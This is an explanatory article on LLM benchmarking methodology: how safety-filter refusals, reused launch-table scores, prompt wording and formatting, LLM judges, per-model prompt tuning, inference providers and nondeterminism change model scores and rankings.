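The testers revised their paper within weeks. Google's Gemini team had seen a draft and helped them try to reproduce Google's numbers, and a reader had noticed that they had tested an unofficial copy of Mixtral. On GSM8K, Gemini Pro's score rose from 69.7% to 76.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 74.6% to 78.0%. On MMLU, Gemini Pro's score rose from 64.1% to 65.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed ahead of Gemini Pro on all ten datasets, so the main conclusion did not change. But the correction to Gemini Pro's GSM8K score was about four times as large as the remaining gap between the two models on that test.

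### Scoring a refusal

The translation test has 1,012 English sentences to translate into each of 20 languages. The score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's safety filter often returned an error instead of a translation. When the prompt contained no examples, the filter blocked more than half of Gemini Pro's replies in 12 of the 20 languages, including Tamil, Irish and Hausa.

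With five examples in the prompt, Gemini Pro scores 53.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 52.4 on the languages Gemini Pro did not block. Over all 20 languages, Gemini Pro scores 21.7 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 40.0. Blocking explains nearly all of that gap, since scores of 53.3 on eight languages and zero on the other twelve would average 21.3.

The first pair of numbers shows how well Gemini Pro translates when it does translate, which is useful to, for instance, a publisher who only needs French and Romanian. The second pair is for somebody who needs all 20 languages and has no other system to fall back on. Both are needed because the first alone would hide that Gemini Pro failed on most of the languages, and the second alone would suggest that it translates French badly.

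Counting a missing translation as zero in the score for all languages is also a choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two averages imply a poor score of about 32 on the blocked languages, and for a medical leaflet, an error message may well be better than a bad translation.

The lead on unblocked languages is also easily reversed. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo leads 51.6 to 50.6 on the eight languages that Gemini Pro mostly answered. Excluding Magahi, an Indian language on which Gemini Pro scored 24.8 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 39.2, puts Gemini Pro back in the lead.

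The way testers count blocked replies can completely change a result. In the first version of the paper, Gemini Pro beat every other system on Waray, a language of the Philippines, scoring 59.1 when given no examples. In the revised version it scored 0.4, and the paper lists Waray as mostly blocked. The first score presumably left out many of the blocked sentences. The effect was small on other datasets. For example, about 2% of the WebArena tasks triggered the filter, and the testers counted them as failures.

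Evaluators had the same problem in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, safety classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. The system refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The article describes a "pure" score, which is meant to measure Fable 5 alone, and a "practical" score, which includes refusals and Opus 4.8's replies. The testing company Artificial Analysis chose the practical score, and about 8% of the tasks in its index went to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

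If GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated the twelve languages that Gemini Pro mostly blocked, the combined average would have been about 40.4 instead of 21.7. That respectable score would mostly reflect GPT-3.5 Turbo's translations.

Fable 5 also offers a rare chance to measure how much the safety system lowers a model's score, because Anthropic has a second model with the same weights, Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) lists their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. According to the table, the difference comes from cases in which Opus 4.8 took over partway through a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, so Anthropic's lead is 4.6 points with Mythos 5 and 0.9 points with Fable 5.

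### Three scores for one model

Three evaluators tested Gemini Pro on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. Google reported 71.8%, Mai and Liang measured 70.0% in their HELM rerun, and the independent testers measured 65.2%. MMLU is long enough that chance does not explain the 6.6-point range. The term "five-shot" doesn't specify the prompt wording, how answers are extracted or how blocked replies are handled, so these may have differed between the tests, and so may the model version.

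In the independent test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.7% and led Gemini Pro by 2.5 points, much less than the range of Gemini Pro's own scores. Comparing that 67.7% with Google's figure for Gemini Pro would instead put Gemini Pro ahead by 4.1 points, and using the HELM figure would put it ahead by 2.3.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was better under that protocol, since both scores come from the same code and its 2.5-point lead is more than four times the standard error. But the range casts doubt on whether the lead would hold under another protocol. Gemini Pro scored 6.6 points lower under the independent protocol than in Google's table, while GPT-3.5 scored only 2.3 points lower, which was enough to reverse their order. The two models were probably close on MMLU when they answered directly. The 8-point gap with worked examples is harder to dismiss, although Google got 79.1% from Gemini Pro by combining reasoning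 with its routing rule and eight answers per question.

### Launch tables in 2026

Developers still fill their launch tables mainly with scores they did not compute themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) says that scores for rival models come from those models' developers unless the document names another source, such as a public leaderboard. Google computed most of the Gemini scores itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* follows the same rule, and Google ran the rival models only on tests for which it found no published score.

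Using a rival's own figure saves money and may be fairer to the rival than a competitor's hasty rerun. Google also took the highest reasoning setting for rivals where it could. The practice becomes a problem when the figures come from different methods, which happens more easily now that many benchmarks test models on longer tasks. For such a task, a model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Google tested Gemini with an internal version of its own scaffold, Antigravity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it only used results from the benchmark's default scaffold, which makes that row much easier to interpret. The 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in R&D World's table comes from OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI.

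In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all published tables for new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced where the numbers came from. Google had taken one score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra repeats whole runs of figures from Anthropic's, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying. Where the developers didn't copy from each other, they sometimes disagreed about the same model:

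| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

In both tables, Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. The comparison within each table may be sound, but a reader who takes Opus 5's score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta will conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is 20 points better. Marie doesn't object to reusing scores as such, but to the fact that a new model may get a fresh test with the latest scaffold and a careful search for good settings, while its rivals appear with old scores or lower reasoning settings.

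Developers also still spend more computation on their own new model, as Google did with Ultra's 32 answers. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports that Artificial Analysis tested Meta's Muse Spark in its "thinking" mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model scored 39.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%. Meta reported 58% in a different mode, called "contemplating". Meta's figure would move Muse Spark from last of the three to first by about 13 points, but that ranking again compares one model's special mode with the others' ordinary results.

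Independent testers can avoid most of this by running every model themselves under published rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies prompts without examples and a temperature of 0 for models that answer directly or 0.6 for models that reason first. The company makes an exception if a developer recommends another temperature, so its procedure is a same-input comparison with a small allowance for best effort.

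### How often the settings are missing

A reader can notice mixed methods only if the publisher describes them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models from public sources such as leaderboards and databases. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric into 50,461 entries, then checked whether each entry had the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, this was only the temperature and the maximum length of the reply. Of all the entries, 96.5% lacked at least one required field, 95.6% lacked the reply limit and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For benchmarks that use scaffolds, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, and no entry had either.

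Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both developers and third parties. In these cases, the developers' entries filled 0.0% of the required fields, compared with 16.6% for third parties.

The zero probably makes developers look worse than they are. The collection is incomplete, and the databases it draws on may omit settings that a company mentions only in a PDF. For example, Google reports in its document on Gemini 3.5 Flash that the tests used default sampling settings, and for a computer-control test it gives the screen resolution, the number of runs and the 100-step limit. But someone comparing ten models on a leaderboard is unlikely to open ten such documents, so settings that aren't published alongside the scores are of limited use.

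Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements may be matching errors. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on a harder version of MMLU, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which will produce some larger differences on short tests.

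Three organisations have published GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and their results range from 84.7% to 98.9%. A rival that scored 92% would be about seven points ahead of GPT-5 using the lowest score and about seven points behind using the highest.

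## Whether model rankings survive a reworded prompt

Evaluators who give every model the same prompt usually assume that a clumsy prompt lowers all the scores about equally and leaves the models in the right order. The experiments with few-shot examples already cast doubt on this assumption. Researchers have also tested it by asking the same questions in many wordings and ranking the models for each wording. The order often changed in the first large tests, but later experiments suggest that much of the change came from how evaluators marked the answers.

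### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, began with 25 tasks from two benchmarks. Ten were very easy language exercises from LMentry, such as writing a word without a given letter. The other 15 were classification and multiple-choice tasks from the much harder BIG-bench Hard. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new versions of each task's instruction in three ways: rephrasing the original, describing the task and writing instructions from that description, and doing the latter in three separate requests with sample questions and answers added along the way. A team member read all 5,044 resulting instructions and discarded 13% as incoherent or off the task.

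Sixteen open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters then answered up to 100 items per instruction, although only the 11 largest took the BIG-bench Hard tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues added 14 tasks for which other researchers had written 7 to 12 paraphrases by hand. Those researchers wrote them after the models were trained, so no model could have seen the wordings.

Each instruction ranks the n models from 1 to n. With m instructions, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the average of these sums. Kendall's W,

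W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. With 100 or more instructions, it is almost equal to the average rank correlation between two instructions picked at random. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On the tasks with handwritten paraphrases, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.91.

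Rewording often reshuffled the models on the easy exercises but mostly preserved their order on the hard tasks. The most dramatic example still comes from the hard tasks, where T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. But Mizrahi and colleagues had searched for the two instructions whose rankings differed most, and a task with 150 instructions has about 11,000 possible pairs.

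It is odd that the easier tasks gave the less stable rankings. Some of the instability is chance. The published scores for the exercise about missing letters are all multiples of 1/26, so it probably has one item per letter of the alphabet, and a score based on 26 items has a standard error of up to 10 points. But chance can't explain what happened to two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 when one word of the instruction changed:

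| Instruction | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that *excludes* the letter … | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that *lacks* the letter … | 12% | 81% |

Flan-T5-XL goes from 5 correct letters to 21, and from well behind the smaller model to far ahead of it.

The way answers were marked probably explains more. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say which of two words was longer. It scored 4% with one instruction and 70% when the same instruction had quotation marks around the two words. Guessing would get about half of these right, so it's more likely that the scoring script didn't recognise the form of the replies than that the model didn't know the answers. On BIG-bench Hard, every instruction came with an example of the expected answer format, which may be why the rankings were steadier there.

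### Formatting and the order of the options

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of the prompt and kept the few-shot examples and their order the same. For example, one format might use "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE -", or one might label the options (A), (B), (C) and another [I], [II], [III].

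Researchers drew ten random prompt formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, which is the score with the best format minus the score with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Using larger models, adding examples or training models to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points in a search over 320 formats. The open models were scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, so replies in an unexpected form can't explain their spreads.

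Sclar and colleagues also compared models in pairs to see how formatting affects rankings. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B leads by at least two points on a test, there is a 14% chance that the other leads by at least two points with a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Two evaluators who each pick a format at random will therefore usually find the same winner, but about one time in seven they will publish opposite results.

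In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. The last column shows the average across the four positions.

| Model | Usual order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
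| Llama 2 70B Chat | 61.1 | 41.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |

Llama 2 7B ranks last of the 11 models on the usual MMLU but first when the correct answer is always A, because it picks A so often. This is the class-balance problem again, with letters as the classes. The usual MMLU spreads correct answers over all four letters, so a preference for one letter wins some points and loses others. Averaging each model's scores over the four answer positions gives the usual ranking, except that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B Chat, which are 0.2 points apart, swap places.

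A random shuffle is a more realistic test. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options in three MMLU subjects, after rewriting questions whose options depended on their order, such as "all of the above". According to the published accuracies, 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, and Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth. But chance could account for many of these moves, because the three subjects have only about 300 questions in total. With that many questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points, and about six points separated third place from eighth before the shuffle.

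In the same study, the ranking barely changed when the instruction left out the subject's name or the prompt ended with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". The contrast with LMentry makes sense because MMLU has enough questions to limit the effect of chance, and with probability scoring no model could lose points for phrasing its reply badly.

### How much of the effect comes from the marking

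The models in these experiments are old, and prompts seem to matter less on some newer tests. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, on which models write out their reasoning before they answer. Across 24 prompts, scores moved by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4 to 5 points on MMLU.

How much this movement affects a ranking depends on the gaps between models. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 points on MMLU-Pro. A change of prompt that moves scores by 4 or 5 points can easily reverse a 1-point lead, but one that moves them by 2 points is very unlikely to reverse a 9-point lead. A test with wider gaps between models and smaller prompt effects therefore gives a more stable ranking, at least until the best models all approach full marks.

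Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, go further and attribute most of the apparent sensitivity to rigid marking. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and marked the answers in two ways. The first was the conventional rule-based method, which used probability scoring for multiple-choice questions. The second used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a "judge", which was given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marked the reply right or wrong.

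On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under the rule and half a point under the judge. The next table gives the average rank correlation between two templates. For the first three benchmarks, it covers only the four open models, because the rule needs probabilities that the other three models didn't provide.

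| Benchmark | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (seven models) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, the rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0.8 if two adjacent models swap places. An average of 0.92 means most templates gave the same ranking or one that differed by a single swap. The rankings on GPQA-Diamond remained much less stable, probably in part because the test is short.

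This is good evidence that the marking exaggerated the problem, but it doesn't show that using a judge fixes it. On the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues changed two things at once. The rule used the model's probabilities without letting it write anything, while the judge marked a written answer. The improvement may come mostly from letting the models write. The MATH result supports this, because there the rule also marked written answers, by simplifying each formula and checking whether it was equivalent to the reference, and the rankings were just as stable as under the judge.

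Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark, each with the replies to all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under every template, compared with 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Rewording the prompt therefore changed whether many questions were answered correctly, but the scores stayed steady because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Steady scores are enough for a ranking, but whether someone who asks a single question gets a correct answer may still depend on the wording.

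### The judge has a prompt too

Someone also has to word the judge model's instructions. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but they used essentially one judging prompt throughout.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took published judging prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" They then used the original and reworded prompts to rank the same four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, on samples of 100 items per task.

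How often the rankings changed depended heavily on the task. When the judge marked answers to SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, for correctness, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On summaries of news articles, 40% of positions changed. With MT-Bench's judging prompt, which asks for an overall mark from 1 to 10, no positions changed on one set of everyday dialogues and 10% changed on another set of conversations.

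Surprisingly, correctness gave the least stable ranking, though it is the most objective of these qualities. Subasic and colleagues measured how well the marks agreed across prompts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Averaged over judges and datasets, it was 0.47 for correctness and only 0.28 for the MT-Bench prompt. The marks agreed less on the kind of task where the ranking held, so disagreement among marks doesn't explain the unstable ranking. The likely explanation is again the size of the gaps between models. Even very noisy marks will put a model first if it writes clearly better dialogue, but a few changed marks can reorder four strong models that answer simple reading questions about equally well.

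Rewording the instructions affected people less than it affected the judges. Ten annotators who received the same versions reached a kappa of 0.80, while the judges averaged 0.40. When the judges got an identical prompt five times, they reached 0.89, so randomness in their output accounts for little of the disagreement.

Hua's judge had an easier task because it only had to decide whether a reply matched a reference answer. Subasic's judges scored replies from one to five for completeness and accuracy, which leaves much more to interpretation. An evaluator with short reference answers is probably better off with a simple right-or-wrong decision, or with a good rule instead of a judge.

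Where a graded judgement is unavoidable, the evaluator can give the judge several prompts and combine the marks. Subasic and colleagues got the best match with human marks by accepting a mark only if more than half of the five prompts produced it. On one dataset, this gave a correlation with human marks of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the plain average. But this method drops items without a majority, which are probably the hardest to judge. When they kept those items and used the average mark for them, the method beat plain averaging on one dataset and did slightly worse on the other two.

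### Averaging over a set of prompts

The same remedy works for the prompts that go to the tested models. The evaluator collects plausible prompts, gives all of them to every model with the same items, and summarises the scores. A language model can write the prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models with and without the 13% of instructions they had discarded, and the rankings barely differed on nearly every task. Checking each prompt by hand may therefore not be worth the trouble.

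How to summarise the scores is a harder choice. Take two imaginary models and three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 70 | 68 | 74 | 84 | 68 |
| Model B | 82 | 81 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 65 |

Model B has the higher mean score, but Model A scores higher whether the evaluator compares the models on their best prompts or their worst.

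The right summary depends on who will use the model. A company that builds one fixed prompt into its product can search for a good one, so it should look at the best score. The mean is more relevant for a chatbot, whose users all phrase their requests differently. In LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct shared first place by best prompt, with 74%, but its average was only 17%. For applications that need both, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score,

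combined = best × (1 − (best − mean)),

with scores written as fractions. In the example, A gets 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.756 and B gets 0.82 × 0.94 = 0.771, so B leads. The formula is a convenience. Nothing makes this particular trade-off between peak and average the correct one.

B's 2-point lead in the mean also needs an error estimate. A leads by 2 points with the first prompt, trails by 11 with the second and leads by 3 with the third. These gaps have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the average over three prompts has a standard error of 4.5, more than twice B's lead. If the gaps kept varying this much, the evaluator would need about 60 prompts for a 2-point lead to be twice its standard error.

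Sclar and colleagues want evaluators to publish the spread as well. They wrote a program that uses half of a fixed number of queries to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, dropping unpromising formats early. The gap between best and worst can only grow as the evaluator tries more prompts. A spread from ten prompts is therefore not comparable with one from a hundred, and evaluators have to report the number of prompts alongside it. Quantiles, such as the score that 5% of prompts fall below, don't tend to grow in this way.

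Running every prompt on every item is expensive. With 100 prompts, MMLU becomes 1.4 million queries per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution from about 2% of them, which costs as much as two ordinary MMLU runs. Their method, PromptEval, has five steps:

1. Draw combinations of one prompt and one item, in such a way that all prompts come up about equally often and so do all items. With this budget, each prompt gets about 280 questions.
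2. Run the model on these combinations and mark the answers.
3. Fit a formula in which each prompt i has a quality θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, both estimated from the marks: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
4. Estimate each prompt's score from its real marks plus the formula's predictions for the items it never met.
5. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

For a question with difficulty −0.8, the formula predicts that the model will answer correctly 73% of the time with a prompt of quality 0.2 and 62% of the time with a prompt of quality −0.3. Because the formula accounts for how difficult each prompt's questions were, a prompt's estimate can draw on results from all the other prompts.

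Maia Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user who knows nothing about prompting might get. The formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every item. If a prompt helps with algebra but hurts on law, that assumption fails, and with so few real marks per prompt, the estimate for that prompt could be noticeably off. The error in the quantiles is smaller, because they depend on the whole set of prompts.

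### Tuning a prompt for each model

The evaluator can also give each model the prompt that suits it best, but this best-effort approach is easy to abuse. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much the choice of prompts can change a ranking. They tested six embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search or group texts by meaning, and these six take a short instruction along with the text.

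Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 tasks, with about 40 prompts for each task. They could put any model in first place, even the one that came last with the default prompts, by giving it its best prompt on every task and giving the other five their worst. Public leaderboards don't work this way, because developers choose prompts only for their own models, but a company that runs all the models for its own launch table controls every prompt. In a milder version, where the favoured model got its best prompts and the others kept the defaults, one model rose from fifth place to third.

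To tune fairly, the evaluator first sets some items aside for trying out prompts. Every model gets the same number of trial prompts on those items. The evaluator then runs each model's best prompt once on the test items, which were not used to choose it.

In their rerun of seven HELM benchmarks, Aali and colleagues used two automatic methods to search for a good prompt for each model. One tries random sets of up to three solved examples. The other, MIPROv2, also has a language model write new instructions. The first made 16 attempts per model and the second made 13, and neither used the test items. Even the most expensive search cost less than $10, so cost is now a weak reason to skip this step.

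A search can still pick a bad prompt if it has too few items. On MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues had only 35 questions for choosing between prompts, which gives a standard error of about 8 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the prompt that MIPROv2 chose and 64.7% with HELM's standard prompt.

Testing on more questions makes prompt rankings more stable, but only slowly. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on three small open models and repeated each comparison on five random samples of questions. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, a different prompt ranked first for Mistral 7B in each of the five samples. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rankings of the 20 prompts agreed well, with a correlation of 0.86, but four different prompts took first place. Good prompts often score almost the same, so the "best" prompt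 for a model is often just one of several equally good ones, and picking the wrong one usually lowers the score only slightly.

To guard against a lucky winner, Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest value of

mean − z × σ / √K,

where K is the number of samples, σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores across them, and z sets how heavily to penalise variation. They used z = 1. In 18 combinations of model, task and sample size, this rule led to a better score than choosing by the mean in six cases, a worse one in four and the same in eight. That is a small benefit at most, though the rule costs nothing to apply.

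One can also object to tuning on principle, because it hides a weakness in models that perform well only after users search for the right words. Aali and colleagues note that HELM's creators deliberately chose simple prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". This argument is good for a test that represents casual users, but weaker for a company that would tune the prompt anyway.

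Aali and colleagues report that the order of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best of five prompts. Many of these changes are within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best prompts, but each score had a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The prompt's effect is clearer on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations based on a patient's notes. o3 Mini led Claude 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude to 35.3% and o3 Mini only to 34.2%. OpenAI built o3 Mini to reason before answering regardless of the prompt, so the gap under the standard prompt mostly reflected whether a model reasons without being told to.

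Most of the benefit came from this one change. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the score was 60.5% with HELM's standard prompt, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the automatic methods. The rankings look much more stable in each model's average over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | Standard prompt | Step by step | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
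| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, and also with the other two prompts that Aali and colleagues tried, but the gaps between them change. Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, always comes last, but it is 23 points behind o3 Mini with the standard prompt and 13 points behind with MIPROv2. Somebody deciding whether the small model is good enough could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from those two columns.

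## Rerunning GPQA-Diamond with the prompt held fixed

Both the wording of a prompt and the provider serving a model can change the gap between two models. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI tested these effects separately on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions. It first varied the prompt and temperature, then held both fixed and varied only the provider. The benchmark was nearly saturated by then; Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* dates its saturation to the winter of 2025. But it suits this comparison because its questions and options are always the same, which leaves testers few things to do differently.

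The defaults in four public libraries of evaluation code still differ. A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the user's request.

| Library | What the prompt asks for | System message | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | the correct answer, with "Let's think step by step" | none | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | step-by-step reasoning and a last line with "Answer:" and the letter | depends on the model | 0.5 |
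| OpenAI's gpt-oss | the final answer as A, B, C or D | none | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | a last line with "Answer:" and the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort, with different prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. None of the differences were statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated a test without changing anything.

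The results show no sign of the huge swings seen in older models, probably because a reasoning model works through the problem with or without an instruction to do so. The prompt could still have a small effect, since a test this short wouldn't reveal a template that lowered the score by two points. Epoch AI also reports that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match those of independent testers, which was often untrue of MMLU.

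### Changing only the provider

The same open-weight model is often available from a dozen providers. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss 120B at its three levels of reasoning effort, along with four models from Chinese developers (Qwen3 235B, GLM-4.6 and two versions of Kimi K2). It ran each model four times per provider and averaged the scores. If a request failed, the software retried it up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed.

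Scores differed between providers for every model, though by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI traced the differences to faults like these:

| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The provider rejected requests because too many had arrived | six providers, mostly with GLM-4.6 |
| Replies came back empty or broke off before reaching the length limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks |
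| The real length limit was lower than the advertised one | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| The reasoning setting never reached the model | Amazon Bedrock |

Some requests also ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it ran out of space. Several of these requests went through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter paid for Epoch AI's use of its platform. The Bedrock fault arose because OpenRouter did not pass on the reasoning setting correctly, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. An evaluator who asked for high effort would have unknowingly published a score for some other level.

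Marking failed requests as wrong answers makes the provider seem to affect the score more than it would in a careful test. If a model can answer 78% of the questions and the provider loses a tenth of the requests, the score drops to about 70%. Epoch AI chose this rule because it wanted to measure the providers. For its own leaderboard, it normally reruns the failed questions until no errors remain.

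Rejected requests can be rerun because the software receives an error message. A reply that breaks off early is harder to detect, since it looks like an ordinary wrong answer. Gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens per reply to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI had to drop the providers that allowed fewer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with small reasoning models on mathematics. Lower length limits reduced their accuracy, and replies that came close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. A low limit hurts a model that writes long solutions more than one that writes short ones, even when both have the same limit.

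The faults are also worse for new models. Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, and Epoch AI says that such problems usually disappear over time. A comparison in the week of an open-weight model's release is therefore likely to underrate it against a commercial model running on its developer's own servers. Using the open model's own developer as the provider would avoid much of this, but third parties often give better guarantees about data security, which matters to an evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret.

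Even with one provider, the choice of programming interface can affect a model's score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a programming benchmark from using its newer interface, and the Chinese company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Most providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older interface, but using that format for every model to keep the requests identical can switch off features that some of the models need.

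### Different replies at temperature zero

A provider that makes no mistakes can still return different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

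The differences start with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose it keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up an enormous number of products for every token. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the code divides these sums among the processor's cores differently for large and small batches. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Usually this affects only the last digits of the probabilities, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends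 on that token.

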